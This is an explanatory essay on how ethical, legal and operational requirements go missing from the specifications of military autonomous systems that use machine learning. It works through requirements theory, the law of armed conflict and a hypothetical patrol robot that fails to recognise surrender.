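# Missing ethical and operational requirements in autonomous systems that use machine learning: how they arise and how testers find them

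## Requirements, testers and the rules of armed conflict

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without continuous human control. Armed forces use or are developing such systems to hunt for mines, carry supplies, monitor terrain and, in some cases, select and attack targets. Many depend on machine learning, which means that engineers have software derive a procedure for the task from a large number of examples instead of writing one out themselves. In other respects, a programme runs much as it does for a truck or a radio. Officials write down what the system must do, a company builds it, and testers compare the result with those requirements.

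The requirements that officials write may be incomplete. A missing requirement is something the system must do or avoid in use that none of its requirements documents state. A missing requirement is hidden if law, orders, training or custom already makes it binding or normal practice. A trained soldier would usually follow hidden requirements without a reminder. A system can fail to meet a missing requirement, hidden or not, and still pass every test its documents call for. Explaining how this happens requires some terms from software engineering and testing, and a few of the rules of war.

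### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, working at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the 1990s, distinguished requirements from specifications, two terms that engineers often use interchangeably. For them, a requirement states what must be true in the world when people use the system. A specification describes the system's behaviour at the boundary where it meets the world. Domain assumptions connect the two. These are things the engineers take to be true of the environment, or of the people in it, whatever the machine does.

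*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying, or more exactly, that the number of entries never exceed the number of coins. The software cannot act on this requirement as it stands. It receives a signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier, but none when the visitor steps inside. It also cannot make anyone pay, since it can only lock and unlock the barrier.

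Two facts about the turnstile close the distance. A visitor cannot enter without first pushing the barrier, and the next visitor cannot push until the first has gone in, so entries never exceed pushes. Also, nobody can push a locked barrier. The engineers can therefore write a specification using only signals that the software sends or receives: keep the barrier locked unless coins outnumber pushes, and relock it in time to stop the next visitor. The result is a short chain:

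entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The first inequality is a fact about the turnstile. The second holds because of what the software does and because a locked barrier does not move. The zoo's requirement does not follow without both inequalities.

Zave and Jackson gave the general form in a paper of 1997, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*:

W, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that one can prove the statement on its right from those on its left. If the domain assumptions W are true and the machine behaves as the specification S describes, then the requirement R holds. (W stands for the world; the 1997 paper uses K, for knowledge.) Zave, summing up the 1997 paper, called the environment "the only thing" when it comes to requirements. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021) applies the same relation to systems with learned components and notes that its level of formality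 can vary. Few engineers could write out a learned model's behaviour as logic, but they can still use the relation to make an argument in plain words more rigorous, by asking what has to be true of the world for a given behaviour to have a given effect.

### Three kinds of gap

The 1997 paper also sets five conditions for calling the work on requirements finished, which Jureta (2015) quotes in full in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. Two are basic checks on the specification S: it must stay within what the machine can observe and control, and it must not contradict the domain assumptions W, since contradictory premises would prove anything. The other three matter more. The customer must have confirmed that R as a whole expresses everything the customer wants, someone must have confirmed that each domain assumption is true, and a proof must show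 that R follows from W and S. Any of these three can fail while the other two hold, and each failure leaves a different kind of gap.

A requirement may be missing from R, the set of stated requirements. The zoo in Jackson and Zave's example requires that nobody enter without paying and that anyone who has paid may enter. If only the first requirement were written down, a turnstile that stayed locked forever would satisfy it. A proof that the system satisfies R would not reveal the omission, because it covers only the requirements in R.

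Or R is on paper and S does not deliver it. If the specification told the software to relock the barrier but set no time limit, a second visitor could push through before the lock closed. The machine would have done exactly what its specification described. (A programming error is a different matter, since there the machine departs from S.)

The assumptions in W can also be false. If two children squeeze through on one push, entries exceed pushes even though the software has worked correctly. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) illustrates this with train doors, an example from the software engineer Axel van Lamsweerde. Software can keep the doors shut on a moving train only if the speed sensor reports motion correctly and the door mechanism responds to the command. The paper recommends writing such assumptions out so that the people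 responsible for the sensor and the mechanism can check them.

Real incidents do not always fit neatly into one category. After the incident with the children, the zoo could make the old assumption true by installing a barrier that admits only one person at a time, specify a second sensor, or change R by letting small children in free. In practice, the classification shows which document somebody has to correct.

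Of these conditions, only the step from W and S to R can be proved. People check the truth of W and the coverage of R "informally", in the 1997 paper's word. Formal checks on a set of requirements are useful, but they start from what people have already put in the set.

Jackson and Zave let the customer determine the requirements, which seems right for a zoo turnstile. A defence ministry buying a robot cannot determine all of them, because some of what the robot must do or avoid comes from law that binds the ministry, whether or not the ministry asks for it. Complete requirements therefore have to do more than satisfy the customer. Together with true domain assumptions, the written requirements must cover everything the system must do or avoid within its stated use.

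### Verification and validation

Testers verify a system by checking whether it was built as specified, and validate it by checking whether it is what its users needed. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines verification as assessing how well a system meets a specification requirement, and validation as assessing it against the sponsor's operational need "in the most realistic environment achievable". That need may include more than any document states.

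The permanently locked turnstile can pass verification and still fail validation. A tester who has only the rule against free entry sends a hundred people to the barrier without coins. None gets in, so the turnstile passes verification. It fails validation as soon as real visitors arrive, because it also keeps out those who pay.

The turnstile fails the Saturday trial, though, only because someone with a coin turned up. If the tester had planned that trial from the same one-line document and hired another hundred fare-dodgers, the turnstile would have passed again. Validation can expose a missing requirement when the people running it know things about the job that the document leaves out. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, likewise finds that checking whether requirements are complete depends heavily on knowledge of the field where the system will be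 used. The same guidebook's definition of "test and evaluation", however, describes comparing the system with its requirements and specifications, and a tester who does only that will mostly be doing verification.

"Validation" has another meaning in machine learning, and the two are easy to confuse. Developers hold some examples back during training and use them to adjust the model; they call these validation data. A good score on validation data is evidence that the model has learned something general about examples of that sort, but it doesn't show that anybody needed a model that does this.

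### Who tests, and what they have to work from

The contractor for a US military system first runs its own tests. Developmental testers, many of them in government teams independent of the contractor, test during development to find faults and check the specification. Operational testers then have typical users run the system in realistic conditions. These stages traditionally happened one after another, but the Department of Defense now wants them to overlap so that results from early trials can still change the design.

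What developers give testers depends on the programme and the contract. Developmental testers usually get the requirements documents and the specification, early versions of the software, simulation models and some access to the system's internal records. For learned components, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes additional materials: data cards and model cards, which summarise the essential facts about a dataset or a model, and independent test data, which developers must keep out of training. Operational testers usually get a system close to its final form, its manuals, operator training, the requirements documents and the concept of operations, which describes how, where and by whom the system will be used.

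Both packages are based on the same few documents. If a requirement was never in those documents, the developers don't have it to hand over. Operational testers have a somewhat better chance of noticing the gap, because their typical users bring their own habits and expectations. For example, a sergeant may object to something that no document forbids.

Under the department's policy, developmental testers should take part while officials are still writing the requirements, to make sure that the key technical ones are measurable, testable and achievable. But the department concedes in its autonomous systems guidebook that testers' involvement has often been minimal. It also describes effective testing there as "nearly impossible" when an autonomous system's requirements and concept of operations are poor.

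### The law of armed conflict and rules of engagement

Much of what a military system must do or avoid comes from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of hostilities internationally. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions contains the rules on attacks. The core rules are also customary law, so they bind states that never ratified the protocol, including the United States. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identifies the rules that matter most for autonomous weapons.

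The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects out of proportion to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Commanders therefore have to compare a forecast of the harm with a forecast of the advantage before they attack.

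Precautions in attack are duties of care. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive.

The law also protects people who are out of the fight, or *hors de combat*. It forbids attacking anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or who cannot resist because of wounds or sickness, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

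Soldiers often cannot tell whether a person is a civilian or a combatant. Owen Daniels and Brian Williams of the Institute for Defense Analyses point out in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, published in War on the Rocks, that the law requires soldiers to treat a person whose status is unclear as a civilian.

All these duties fall on people. Bruun and colleagues report that, after a decade of talks between governments, it is well established that the law applies to humans and not to machines. Governments broadly accept that commanders may rely on autonomous functions for some of the work of complying, but disagree about how much.

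Rules of engagement are orders from a competent military authority on when and how force may be used in a given operation. They must stay within the law of armed conflict, but they can be much stricter, for reasons of policy or diplomacy or to prevent friendly fire. For example, the law generally allows a soldier to attack an enemy combatant who is walking away, but the rules of engagement for a peacekeeping mission might allow fire only at someone who is committing a hostile act or is plainly about to. The law is public and changes slowly, whereas rules of engagement change between operations, and sometimes during one, and armed forces often keep them secret. An engineer can look up Additional Protocol I before writing a specification, but the rules of engagement for the operation in which the system will eventually be used probably do not exist yet.

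### The patrol robot

A hypothetical unarmed robot moves ahead of soldiers on patrol. A learned classifier assigns each person in the robot's camera image a label from a fixed list. When the result suggests a possible threat, the robot sends a flag to an operator, who decides what to do. The developers trained the classifier on labeled images, and they score it by how often it reproduces those labels.

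The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research agency, has funded a programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy. In War on the Rocks, Daniels and Williams describe it as an unarmed system meant to go ahead of a patrol and identify threats to soldiers and civilians. They belonged to a group of lawyers, philosophers and military specialists that examined the design from the start.

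The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems does not expressly cover an unarmed robot like this, but the Department of Defense recommends following the directive's principles for all autonomous systems. If a soldier fires because of something the robot flagged, the robot's output becomes part of how that soldier verified the target.

The hypothetical robot's only written requirement is that it must flag a person holding a weapon within two seconds. In Zave and Jackson's terms, this requirement (R) concerns a person, a weapon and an operator, but the software has only a stream of images and a radio. The assumptions about the world (W) must therefore include that a weapon in someone's hand shows up in the image and that a flag, once sent, reaches the operator in time. If a wall blocks the radio, W is false. If the specification (S) lets the software collect three seconds of video before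 it classifies anyone, S cannot satisfy R, however good the model is.

Suppose the engineers have dealt with both problems. Testers stage two hundred encounters with armed role-players, and the operator gets a flag within two seconds every time, so the robot passes verification.

Jackson and Zave asked whether the requirement for their turnstile was really about a barrier, admitting visitors, or the zoo's profits. One could similarly ask whether the robot's requirement is about a signal on a screen, the safety of the soldiers behind it, or the treatment of everyone the patrol meets. Whoever wrote the one-line requirement chose the signal. Now the patrol takes the robot down a street full of people, some armed but most not. Nobody has written down what else the robot must do there, or what it must never do.

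## Why legal and ethical rules stay out of the specification

Most of what the patrol robot must do or avoid in that street is already written down. A treaty covers part of it, military manuals interpret the treaty, and the orders for the operation will add more. But engineers build from a different set of documents, which tend to omit these rules, mostly for reasons other than carelessness.

### Duties that fall on people

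The law of armed conflict binds humans, not machines, as Bruun and colleagues reported. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions, gives its main duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, reprinted by the International Committee of the Red Cross in *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, also places the legal duties on the persons who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, writes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that the law "imposes obligations on belligerents, not their equipment".

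An engineer who searches the treaties will find no rules that explicitly mention autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2025) acknowledges this in a position paper, but adds that the rules are technology neutral, so they apply whatever weapon the attacker uses. An official could understand this correctly and still conclude that verifying targets is the commander's job and doesn't belong in the specification.

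That conclusion is wrong, because the commander will use the robot for part of the job. If soldiers use its flags to verify targets, it has to send them something they can check, such as a recent picture. No treaty states this requirement, so somebody has to derive it, much as the engineers in Jackson and Zave's zoo example derived a rule about locking a barrier from a rule about paying visitors. This takes a lawyer's knowledge of the duty and an engineer's knowledge of the signals, but probably neither will do it unless a programme gives them the task jointly.

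Some duties are easy to turn into requirements once somebody notices them. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations generally, and according to the official commentary these include troop movements with a view to combat. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, cites the lawyers Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who conclude that an autonomous ground vehicle should avoid injuring civilians or damaging their buildings, and that an aircraft that loses its radio link should not crash into civilian property. On this reading, the unarmed patrol robot has a hidden requirement about how it drives through a crowd. Engineers may overlook it because most people would associate Article 57 with bombing.

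### Standards without numbers

Testers need a line between pass and fail, but legal rules often define it with words such as "feasible", "excessive" and "reasonable". Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, gives the example of the duty to use "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. This rule can be very restrictive or permit almost anything, depending on how high the standard of reasonableness is set. Schieman also cites psychological research in which people judged what was reasonable by social norms and context, so two allied armies may understand the word slightly differently.

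What counts as reasonable also depends on what a person could have known. After the Second World War, the judges in the Hostages Case, one of the Nuremberg trials, ruled that courts must judge a commander on the information reasonably available when he decided. Wood applies this to wounded enemies. The law requires more of infantry clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look before they fire, than of a pilot passing overhead at speed. This makes it hard to write a specification, because the legal standard then varies with the design. For example, soldiers may have to check more if their robot has a better camera.

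The vagueness is useful to the people who apply the law. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who suggests that it may be deliberate because it leaves room for expert judgement and lets commanders defend a decision later by appealing to their experience. Venkatasubramanian worries about systems that learn from labelled examples, because they need a precise label for each case and the law's drafters may have avoided that precision.

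In July 2023 the US Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual. The announcement, *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, describes the rule on doubt as a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A classifier usually attaches a score to each label, such as 0.7 for "armed", but the rule doesn't specify what score would indicate a military objective. The software needs a threshold, and if no official chooses it, an engineer will, perhaps by taking the one that produces the fewest errors on the test images. That choice treats a false alarm about a civilian and a missed gunman as equally bad, a judgment that nobody with legal authority made.

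The same revision shows that official interpretations of the law can change during a programme. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* describes how the department rewrote the manual's section on assessing information and added one on feasible precautions to verify targets. A team that wrote its requirements in 2021 would have worked from the older text.

Human commanders sometimes struggle to apply the rules too. Blank and Guiora, in *Updating the Commander's Toolbox*, argue that where insurgents hide among the population and apparent civilians sometimes fight, it is "nearly impossible" to decide who is a legitimate target. In such places, officials have no settled human practice to copy into a requirement.

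### Orders that arrive after the design

Rules of engagement come late and are often secret, so engineers usually have to write the specification without them. Even a copy of the rules would be incomplete, because armed forces rely on trained people to fill in the rest. According to the official commentary on Article 57, which Jensen quotes, the drafters wanted its duties to cover junior officers in close combat, so the high command must instruct its personnel well enough for even low ranks to act correctly.

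Jensen also quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who notes that a commander setting the rules of engagement exercises one kind of control, a commander ordering a particular attack another, and the person carrying it out perhaps a third. Each can settle questions the others left open. Suppose the rules of engagement allow soldiers to fire only at someone committing a hostile act. An instructor shows them what hostile acts tend to look like in the region, and the company commander adds that he wants no confrontations near the market. A robot sent to the same street as these soldiers has only the guidance built into its software.

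The US directive tries to address part of the problem by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other relevant constraints that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Time and area are easy to specify for a machine, but it is much harder to specify the commander's reason for wanting the market quiet, which a good sergeant would use to work out what to do about a funeral that nobody had mentioned.

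Engineers cannot specify orders that nobody has issued yet, but they can require the system to accept such orders later. An operator would need to be able to narrow the area, switch off a category of flag or change a threshold in the field, and to see that the change has taken effect. A programme that waits for the actual rules of engagement before setting these requirements will probably find that the software has no way to apply the rules.

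### What the concept of operations leaves to common sense

The same thing happens with the concept of operations, which is the closest most programmes come to a description of the job. According to the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, officials have traditionally written the concept of operations around what humans need to know. They leave out many assumptions because they can rely on people to infer them correctly.

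The patrol robot's concept of operations might say that it "moves ahead of the patrol and reports threats". A sergeant would understand that "threats" excludes the patrol itself. The robot's single requirement, to flag any person holding a weapon, has no such exclusion, so the robot will flag the local police, and it will flag the soldiers behind it whenever it turns its camera around. A sergeant would also know that the robot should not park in a doorway the patrol needs or report the same man forty times. These requirements are operational and no law imposes them, but they are missing for the same reason as many of the legal ones.

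The department wants officials to make such information explicit for designers and testers, but admits that this has limits. An autonomous system works in uncertain environments, so nobody writing its requirements can know every situation it will meet. A behaviour that is right in one situation may also be wrong in another, so complete requirements would have to state both the actions open to the system and when each is correct. Human operators learn much of this over years of training and experience. In its discussion of safety, the department calls transferring that knowledge into design "a massive, complicated endeavor".

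### The department's own diagnosis

A rule can disappear from a specification even after somebody has thought of it, as an example in the guidebook shows. Systems engineers want a robot arm to avoid objects in its workspace while it picks up a tool. If they have no background in autonomy, they may write that the arm shall not contact objects and also that it shall grasp the tool, which is a contradiction. They may then try to fix the first requirement by listing the objects the arm must avoid, but no list can include everything that might enter the workspace. Or they may delete every statement about behaviour as "untestable" or "not specific enough" and keep only a high-level sentence that gives the designer almost no guidance.

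Legal duties seem likely to stay in a specification only as general statements. "The system shall comply with the law of armed conflict" can pass every review because nobody objects to it, but each attempt to say what it means for a camera and a radio fails the rule that requirements must be specific and verifiable. That rule is sensible, but here it removes the requirements that matter most.

The department found that requirements and specifications do not detail ethical actions in ways that testers can check empirically. Under its five ethical principles for AI, systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department concedes that there are no clear, established standards for implementing, testing or evaluating these principles in autonomous systems, that different agencies may interpret such principles differently, and that the five were never meant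 to cover every ethical problem.

The term "governable" leaves out details that a tester needs. The department's list of risks includes a system that behaves in an unintended way and that nobody can then switch off. A tester could press the stop button and time the result, but would need to know how many seconds are acceptable and whether the robot has to stop when the radio link is poor. Similarly, to test whether the robot is "equitable", a tester could compare its error rates for different groups of people, but would need someone to say which groups and how large a difference is too large.

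The department's own illustration is a dilemma about whether to field a system. The system is wanted for an operation, and sending it at once might save lives, but some of the expected conditions remain untested and it has already behaved in unintended ways. The department asks whether anyone can ethically employ it and does not answer. No statement of what the system must do would resolve this dilemma.

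For each challenge, the department lists methods that can help. It includes its method for writing autonomy requirements and specifications in the lists for requirements and safety but not in the list for ethics, although it describes the ethics problem as a failure of requirements. That leaves testers with hazard analysis, simulation and monitoring, which can help them find ethical gaps, but someone still has to write the missing rules.

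The guidebook is somewhat credible as evidence because the department is describing a weakness in its own practice, after consulting specialists in autonomy and testing. However, it does not identify specific programmes or give a number of cases, so it cannot show how often ethical requirements are missing.

### A person who surrenders

The rule protecting people who surrender is a useful example because hardly anyone disputes it. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking a person who "is recognized or who, in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. The words "should be recognized" set an objective standard. A soldier who attacks someone showing a white flag in plain view cannot claim as a defence that he failed to notice it.

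In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that surrender is so old and fundamental a practice that the written law under-represents it. Most treaties mention it only in passing, as one way to become *hors de combat*, or in connection with perfidy, the offence of abusing a protected status in order to attack, for example by pretending to surrender. The drafters could assume that every soldier knew what surrender was. Engineers who start from the treaty text are therefore working from rules that rely on knowledge an autonomous system doesn't have.

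| What a soldier brings | What engineers would have to state for a machine |
|---|---|
| Recognises raised hands, a white flag, a dropped rifle or a shouted phrase | Which gestures, objects and words count, in which languages, at what range and in what light |
| Connects one act with the next, as when someone drops a weapon and then leaves cover | How long to watch, and which sequences of acts count |
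| Knows the setting, and that white cloth on a washing line means nothing | Which facts about the place change the meaning of a signal |
| Hesitates when unsure, looks again, calls out | What to do when the evidence is mixed, and for how long |
| Stays alert for a trick | Which later acts end the protection, and how fast the assessment must change |
| Remembers who has surrendered when they pass behind a wall | How to keep track of the person and pass the information on |

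Sparrow sees two difficulties for machines in recognising surrender. The first is perception. He suggests that a system might identify enemy troops by looking for a body-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That would find people with guns, but the system must also work out what they are doing. The second difficulty is that signals of surrender are conventional and depend on context, so he thinks the machine would have to interpret human intentions.

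Sparrow's assessment of the technology is partly out of date. He wrote that even the best computer vision of 2015 could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving system, and he expected the problem of recognising surrender to last perhaps several decades. Eleven years later, Wood claims that machines can reliably recognise patterns such as laying down arms and raising hands, and that some platforms can already do this. He gives no error rates, though, and a rate measured on cooperative volunteers in daylight would be weak evidence of performance in smoke or darkness.

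Wood also argues that a machine does not have to read minds. Article 41 protects someone who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender, so that person must make a recognised signal. Such signals normally come with actions that leave the person unable to fight, such as putting the weapon down. This is a fair reading of the text, and it narrows the engineers' task. They still have to account for context, because protection under the article also depends on what an attacker should have recognised "in the circumstances".

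The patrol robot has no weapon and cannot violate Article 41 by itself, but it can help somebody else to. Imagine a man who comes out of a building holding a rifle above his head by the barrel and walks slowly towards the soldiers. He is holding a weapon. The robot flags him within two seconds, exactly as required, and the operator receives a warning about an armed person at the moment when the man is trying to give up. If the developers gave the classifier only the labels "armed" and "unarmed", no amount of accuracy would help him. (Whether their training images include anyone surrendering is a further problem.)

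Fixing this by suppressing the flag whenever someone's hands are up would create a different problem, because an enemy who learned of the rule could walk up to the patrol with his hands raised and a grenade in one of them. Under the law, a person who feigns surrender loses protection as soon as he commits a hostile act. A soldier deals with this risk by watching the person, and a specification would need to include something equivalent.

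Sparrow considers four ways around the problem for armed systems and argues that none fully succeeds. In Jackson and Zave's terms, they would change different documents. Making the weapon request human permission to attack adds a behaviour to the specification. Limiting its targets or munitions, or confining it to settings such as undersea warfare, changes the stated use. Giving soldiers electronic surrender beacons adds the seemingly optimistic domain assumption that an enemy who wants to surrender will have a working beacon. Sparrow is less concerned about weapons that strike soon after launch, since their targets have little time to surrender before the strike, but his concern grows the longer a weapon operates on its own.

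### Whether anyone can write the rules down

Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, gives reasons to doubt that adding rows to the table above would be enough. He starts from the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that machines need only follow the law better than soldiers, who sometimes commit atrocities. Schieman accepts that soldiers break the law, but points out that they almost always understand what it required of them, and he thinks people underestimate how hard it is to understand this.

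Legal rules are hard to specify partly because they take such different forms. A computer instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0" leaves nothing to interpret, while a moral rule such as "always treat people with respect" governs countless situations without mentioning any of them. Laws fall between these extremes, and some order, some permit and some forbid. They also interact, so following them takes what Schieman calls global reasoning. Whether a soldier may fire at the man with the rifle depends on the rule about surrender, the exception for hostile acts, the duty to verify targets and whatever the rules of engagement add. Encoding the surrender rule alone, even perfectly, would not be enough to make a system follow the law.

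Schieman calls it an empirical question whether the problem can be solved. Language models have since become much better at using words like "reasonable" the way people do, which weakens his argument from vagueness. This improvement is of limited help to testers, because they still need an agreed right answer to compare the machine's answer with.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the law never required a machine to follow it. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, describe the law as a balance states have struck between fighting effectively and limiting harm, and warn that misreading its rules would upset that balance. They hold that using an autonomous weapon can be lawful if the use complies with existing rules. Wood similarly argues that critics judge the weapon when they should judge the attack. A system that recognises only tanks may be lawful in a desert but unlawful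 beside a building site where it might mistake excavators for tanks.

Wood's hardest case is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and an expected three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. Wood concludes that the drone does not violate distinction, since the commander directs it at a military objective, and that the law would require the commander to prefer it to the bomb. He answers the objection that the drone is targeting cleaners by arguing that a machine cannot carry out an "attack" in the legal sense and only executes a process on the commander's behalf.

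The comparison works partly because the bomb is the only alternative. If soldiers who can tell a mop from a rifle could take the building at acceptable risk, the duty to minimise civilian harm might rule out the drone as well. But if Wood is right, his commander can make a lawful choice only because somebody has established that the drone confuses mops with rifles, and roughly how often. Wood says that users must ask what a system does reliably, what it does poorly and where its errors would endanger civilians. So even on this permissive reading of the law, the programme must give the commander a description of the system's failures.

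Schieman and Wood disagree less than they seem to, and could both be right, because they address different questions. Schieman asks whether a machine could follow the law, while Wood asks whether a person can lawfully use a machine that doesn't.

Governments have not settled how much of the legal judgement a person may hand over to an autonomous system. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) still treats the type and degree of human involvement that the law requires as something to be identified. In Jensen's survey of positions that states took in 2019, Greece and Germany supported the view that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said that human control could be useful but should not be an end in itself. Jensen sides with Ney, arguing that the rules on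 precautions prescribe an analysis but do not require a human to perform it. The ICRC (2026) holds that the law does require human assessments specific to the context. A company that sells the same robot to Germany and the United States may therefore need two sets of requirements, and neither government can currently tell it exactly what its own set should contain.

### Specifying what the person needs

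Much of this dispute matters less once the programme separates encoding the legal judgement, so that the software decides whether a person has surrendered, from specifying what the system must do so that a human can decide. The ICRC took the second approach in a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes, saying that where forces use AI in attacks, its design and use "must enable combatants to make these judgements". This is still too general to test, but it describes the behaviour of equipment, which engineers know how to work with.

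The patrol robot could send every flag with the picture that caused it and the time the picture was taken. When a person's hands are out of view, the robot might report that, whereas a simpler design would report "unarmed". If someone drops a rifle or raises their hands after the first flag, the robot would send an update. The software would not need to understand surrender, and a person who can keep watching would judge whether a surrender is feigned.

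Encoding a rule can still be sensible if the encoded rule is stricter than the law. Wood mentions a cautious targeting program that would treat anyone whose participation in the fighting is unclear as a civilian until it has conclusive evidence. Such a program doesn't have to interpret the vague part of the law. It will miss some real fighters, so someone with the authority to accept that risk should decide whether to encode the rule this way.

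When a weapon selects and attacks targets without human approval, the commander has to exercise judgement earlier, when deciding whether to send it. The commander needs limits on time and area that the weapon will keep to, and a record of its known mistakes.

Handing the judgement to a person also makes the domain assumptions more important. The man with the rifle above his head is safer with the revised robot only if the operator looks at the picture, has time to understand it and can reach the soldiers before they fire. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Jensen quotes, say that a human who simply presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. An operator with eleven flags on the screen, most of them for police officers, may be close to doing this. The specification cannot ensure that the operator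 looks at the picture, so testers would have to check this with real operators and a realistic number of flags.

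## How development and machine learning add further omissions

Requirements would still go missing even if a programme took that advice and had a lawyer and an engineer together turn every legal duty into something the robot must send, show or stop doing. Engineers lose some requirements during ordinary development and never find others, and they did so long before machine learning.

### Errors in two spacecraft

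Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied software errors from Voyager and Galileo, two NASA projects to explore the outer planets. The errors emerged during integration and system testing, when engineers put the parts together and ran them as a whole. For each error with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo, she identified the fault in the program and the human mistake behind it, such as misreading an interface document. She then identified what in the project had made that mistake likely, such as poor communication between systems engineers and programmers.

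About half of these errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were behavioural faults, in which the software performed a function incorrectly. In other cases the software lacked an operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. For both kinds of fault, the main human mistake was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of that sort. Misunderstandings between teams caused the great majority of faults at the interfaces between the software and the rest of the spacecraft, and misunderstandings within a team caused far fewer.

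"Nearly half" is a share of the errors that involved recognising requirements, not of all 209 errors. Lutz could also count only the errors that testing had exposed, so her sample would omit any missing requirement that no test touched on.

She found that the less serious errors more often began in the design phase, while the safety-related ones came from inadequate requirements. A review that only compares the design with the requirements is therefore more likely to catch the less serious errors than the safety-related ones.

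Engineers wrote the software for both spacecraft by hand decades ago, but missing requirements are still a common source of failure. NASA (2023) compiled 55 high-impact software failures in aerospace and attributed 40% of the errors to absent code. This category includes missing capabilities and unanticipated situations that the software could not handle, so the figure is not directly comparable with Lutz's. In the same data, software was much more likely to fail by producing wrong output than by producing none. A system with a missing requirement will therefore probably keep running and give its users no reason to suspect a problem.

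In the Department of Defense's robot arm example, the engineers either list the objects the arm should avoid or delete the behaviour as untestable. Both choices leave a gap in the requirements, and somebody will still determine what the arm does when it meets an unlisted object, such as a coffee cup. If the arm has a learned controller, the person who assembles the training examples may make that decision. The department warns that learned components may use "deeply buried, undocumented optimization criteria" and interact with one another unpredictably.

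### The specification nobody wrote

To train the patrol robot's classifier, engineers choose a set of labels, collect examples and pick a loss function, a formula that scores each mistake during training. These choices determine what the model does, much as a specification determines what a programmer writes. But few people would call them a specification, and they may not appear in any requirements document.

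The classifier has two labels, "armed" and "unarmed". It gives each person in the image a score for each label, and the two scores add up to one. The man who holds his rifle above his head to surrender might get 0.94 for "armed" and 0.06 for "unarmed". A better model would give him 0.99 for "armed". The classifier cannot output that he is surrendering, because nobody gave it a label for surrendering.

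The examples settle other questions, sometimes by accident. The robot's requirement concerns a person *holding* a weapon, so an annotator who sees a photo of a farmer with a rifle slung across his back has to decide whether that counts. If the annotators' instructions don't mention slung rifles, each annotator will guess, and the model will learn a mix of their guesses. The developers may also have photographed only young men in daylight, so the robot might work less well on women at dusk even though nobody decided that it should.

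The usual loss function for a classifier, called cross-entropy, gives each image a penalty of

loss = −log *p*

where *p* is the score that the model gave to the annotator's label. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training adjusts the model to bring the average penalty down. The formula contains nothing about how many flags the operator already has on the screen, or what might happen to a person the robot flags, so training does nothing to avoid harm of either kind.

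Averaging also gives rare cases little weight. If 20 out of 100,000 test images show somebody surrendering, and the model gets all 20 wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points, so developers trying to raise the score have little reason to work on those cases.

Once the model is trained, someone must choose the score above which the robot sends a flag. Suppose that missing a gunman has a cost M and falsely flagging an unarmed person has a cost F. If the score *p* is a reliable probability that the person is armed, a flag has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)F, while staying silent has an expected cost of *p*M. The robot should therefore send the flag when

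*p* > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a gunman is nine times as bad, it falls to 0.1. An official who decides how bad each mistake is has at least made the judgement openly. But no threshold would help the man with the raised rifle. He is armed, so flagging him is neither a miss nor a false alarm, and the formula doesn't account for the harm of endangering someone who is trying to surrender.

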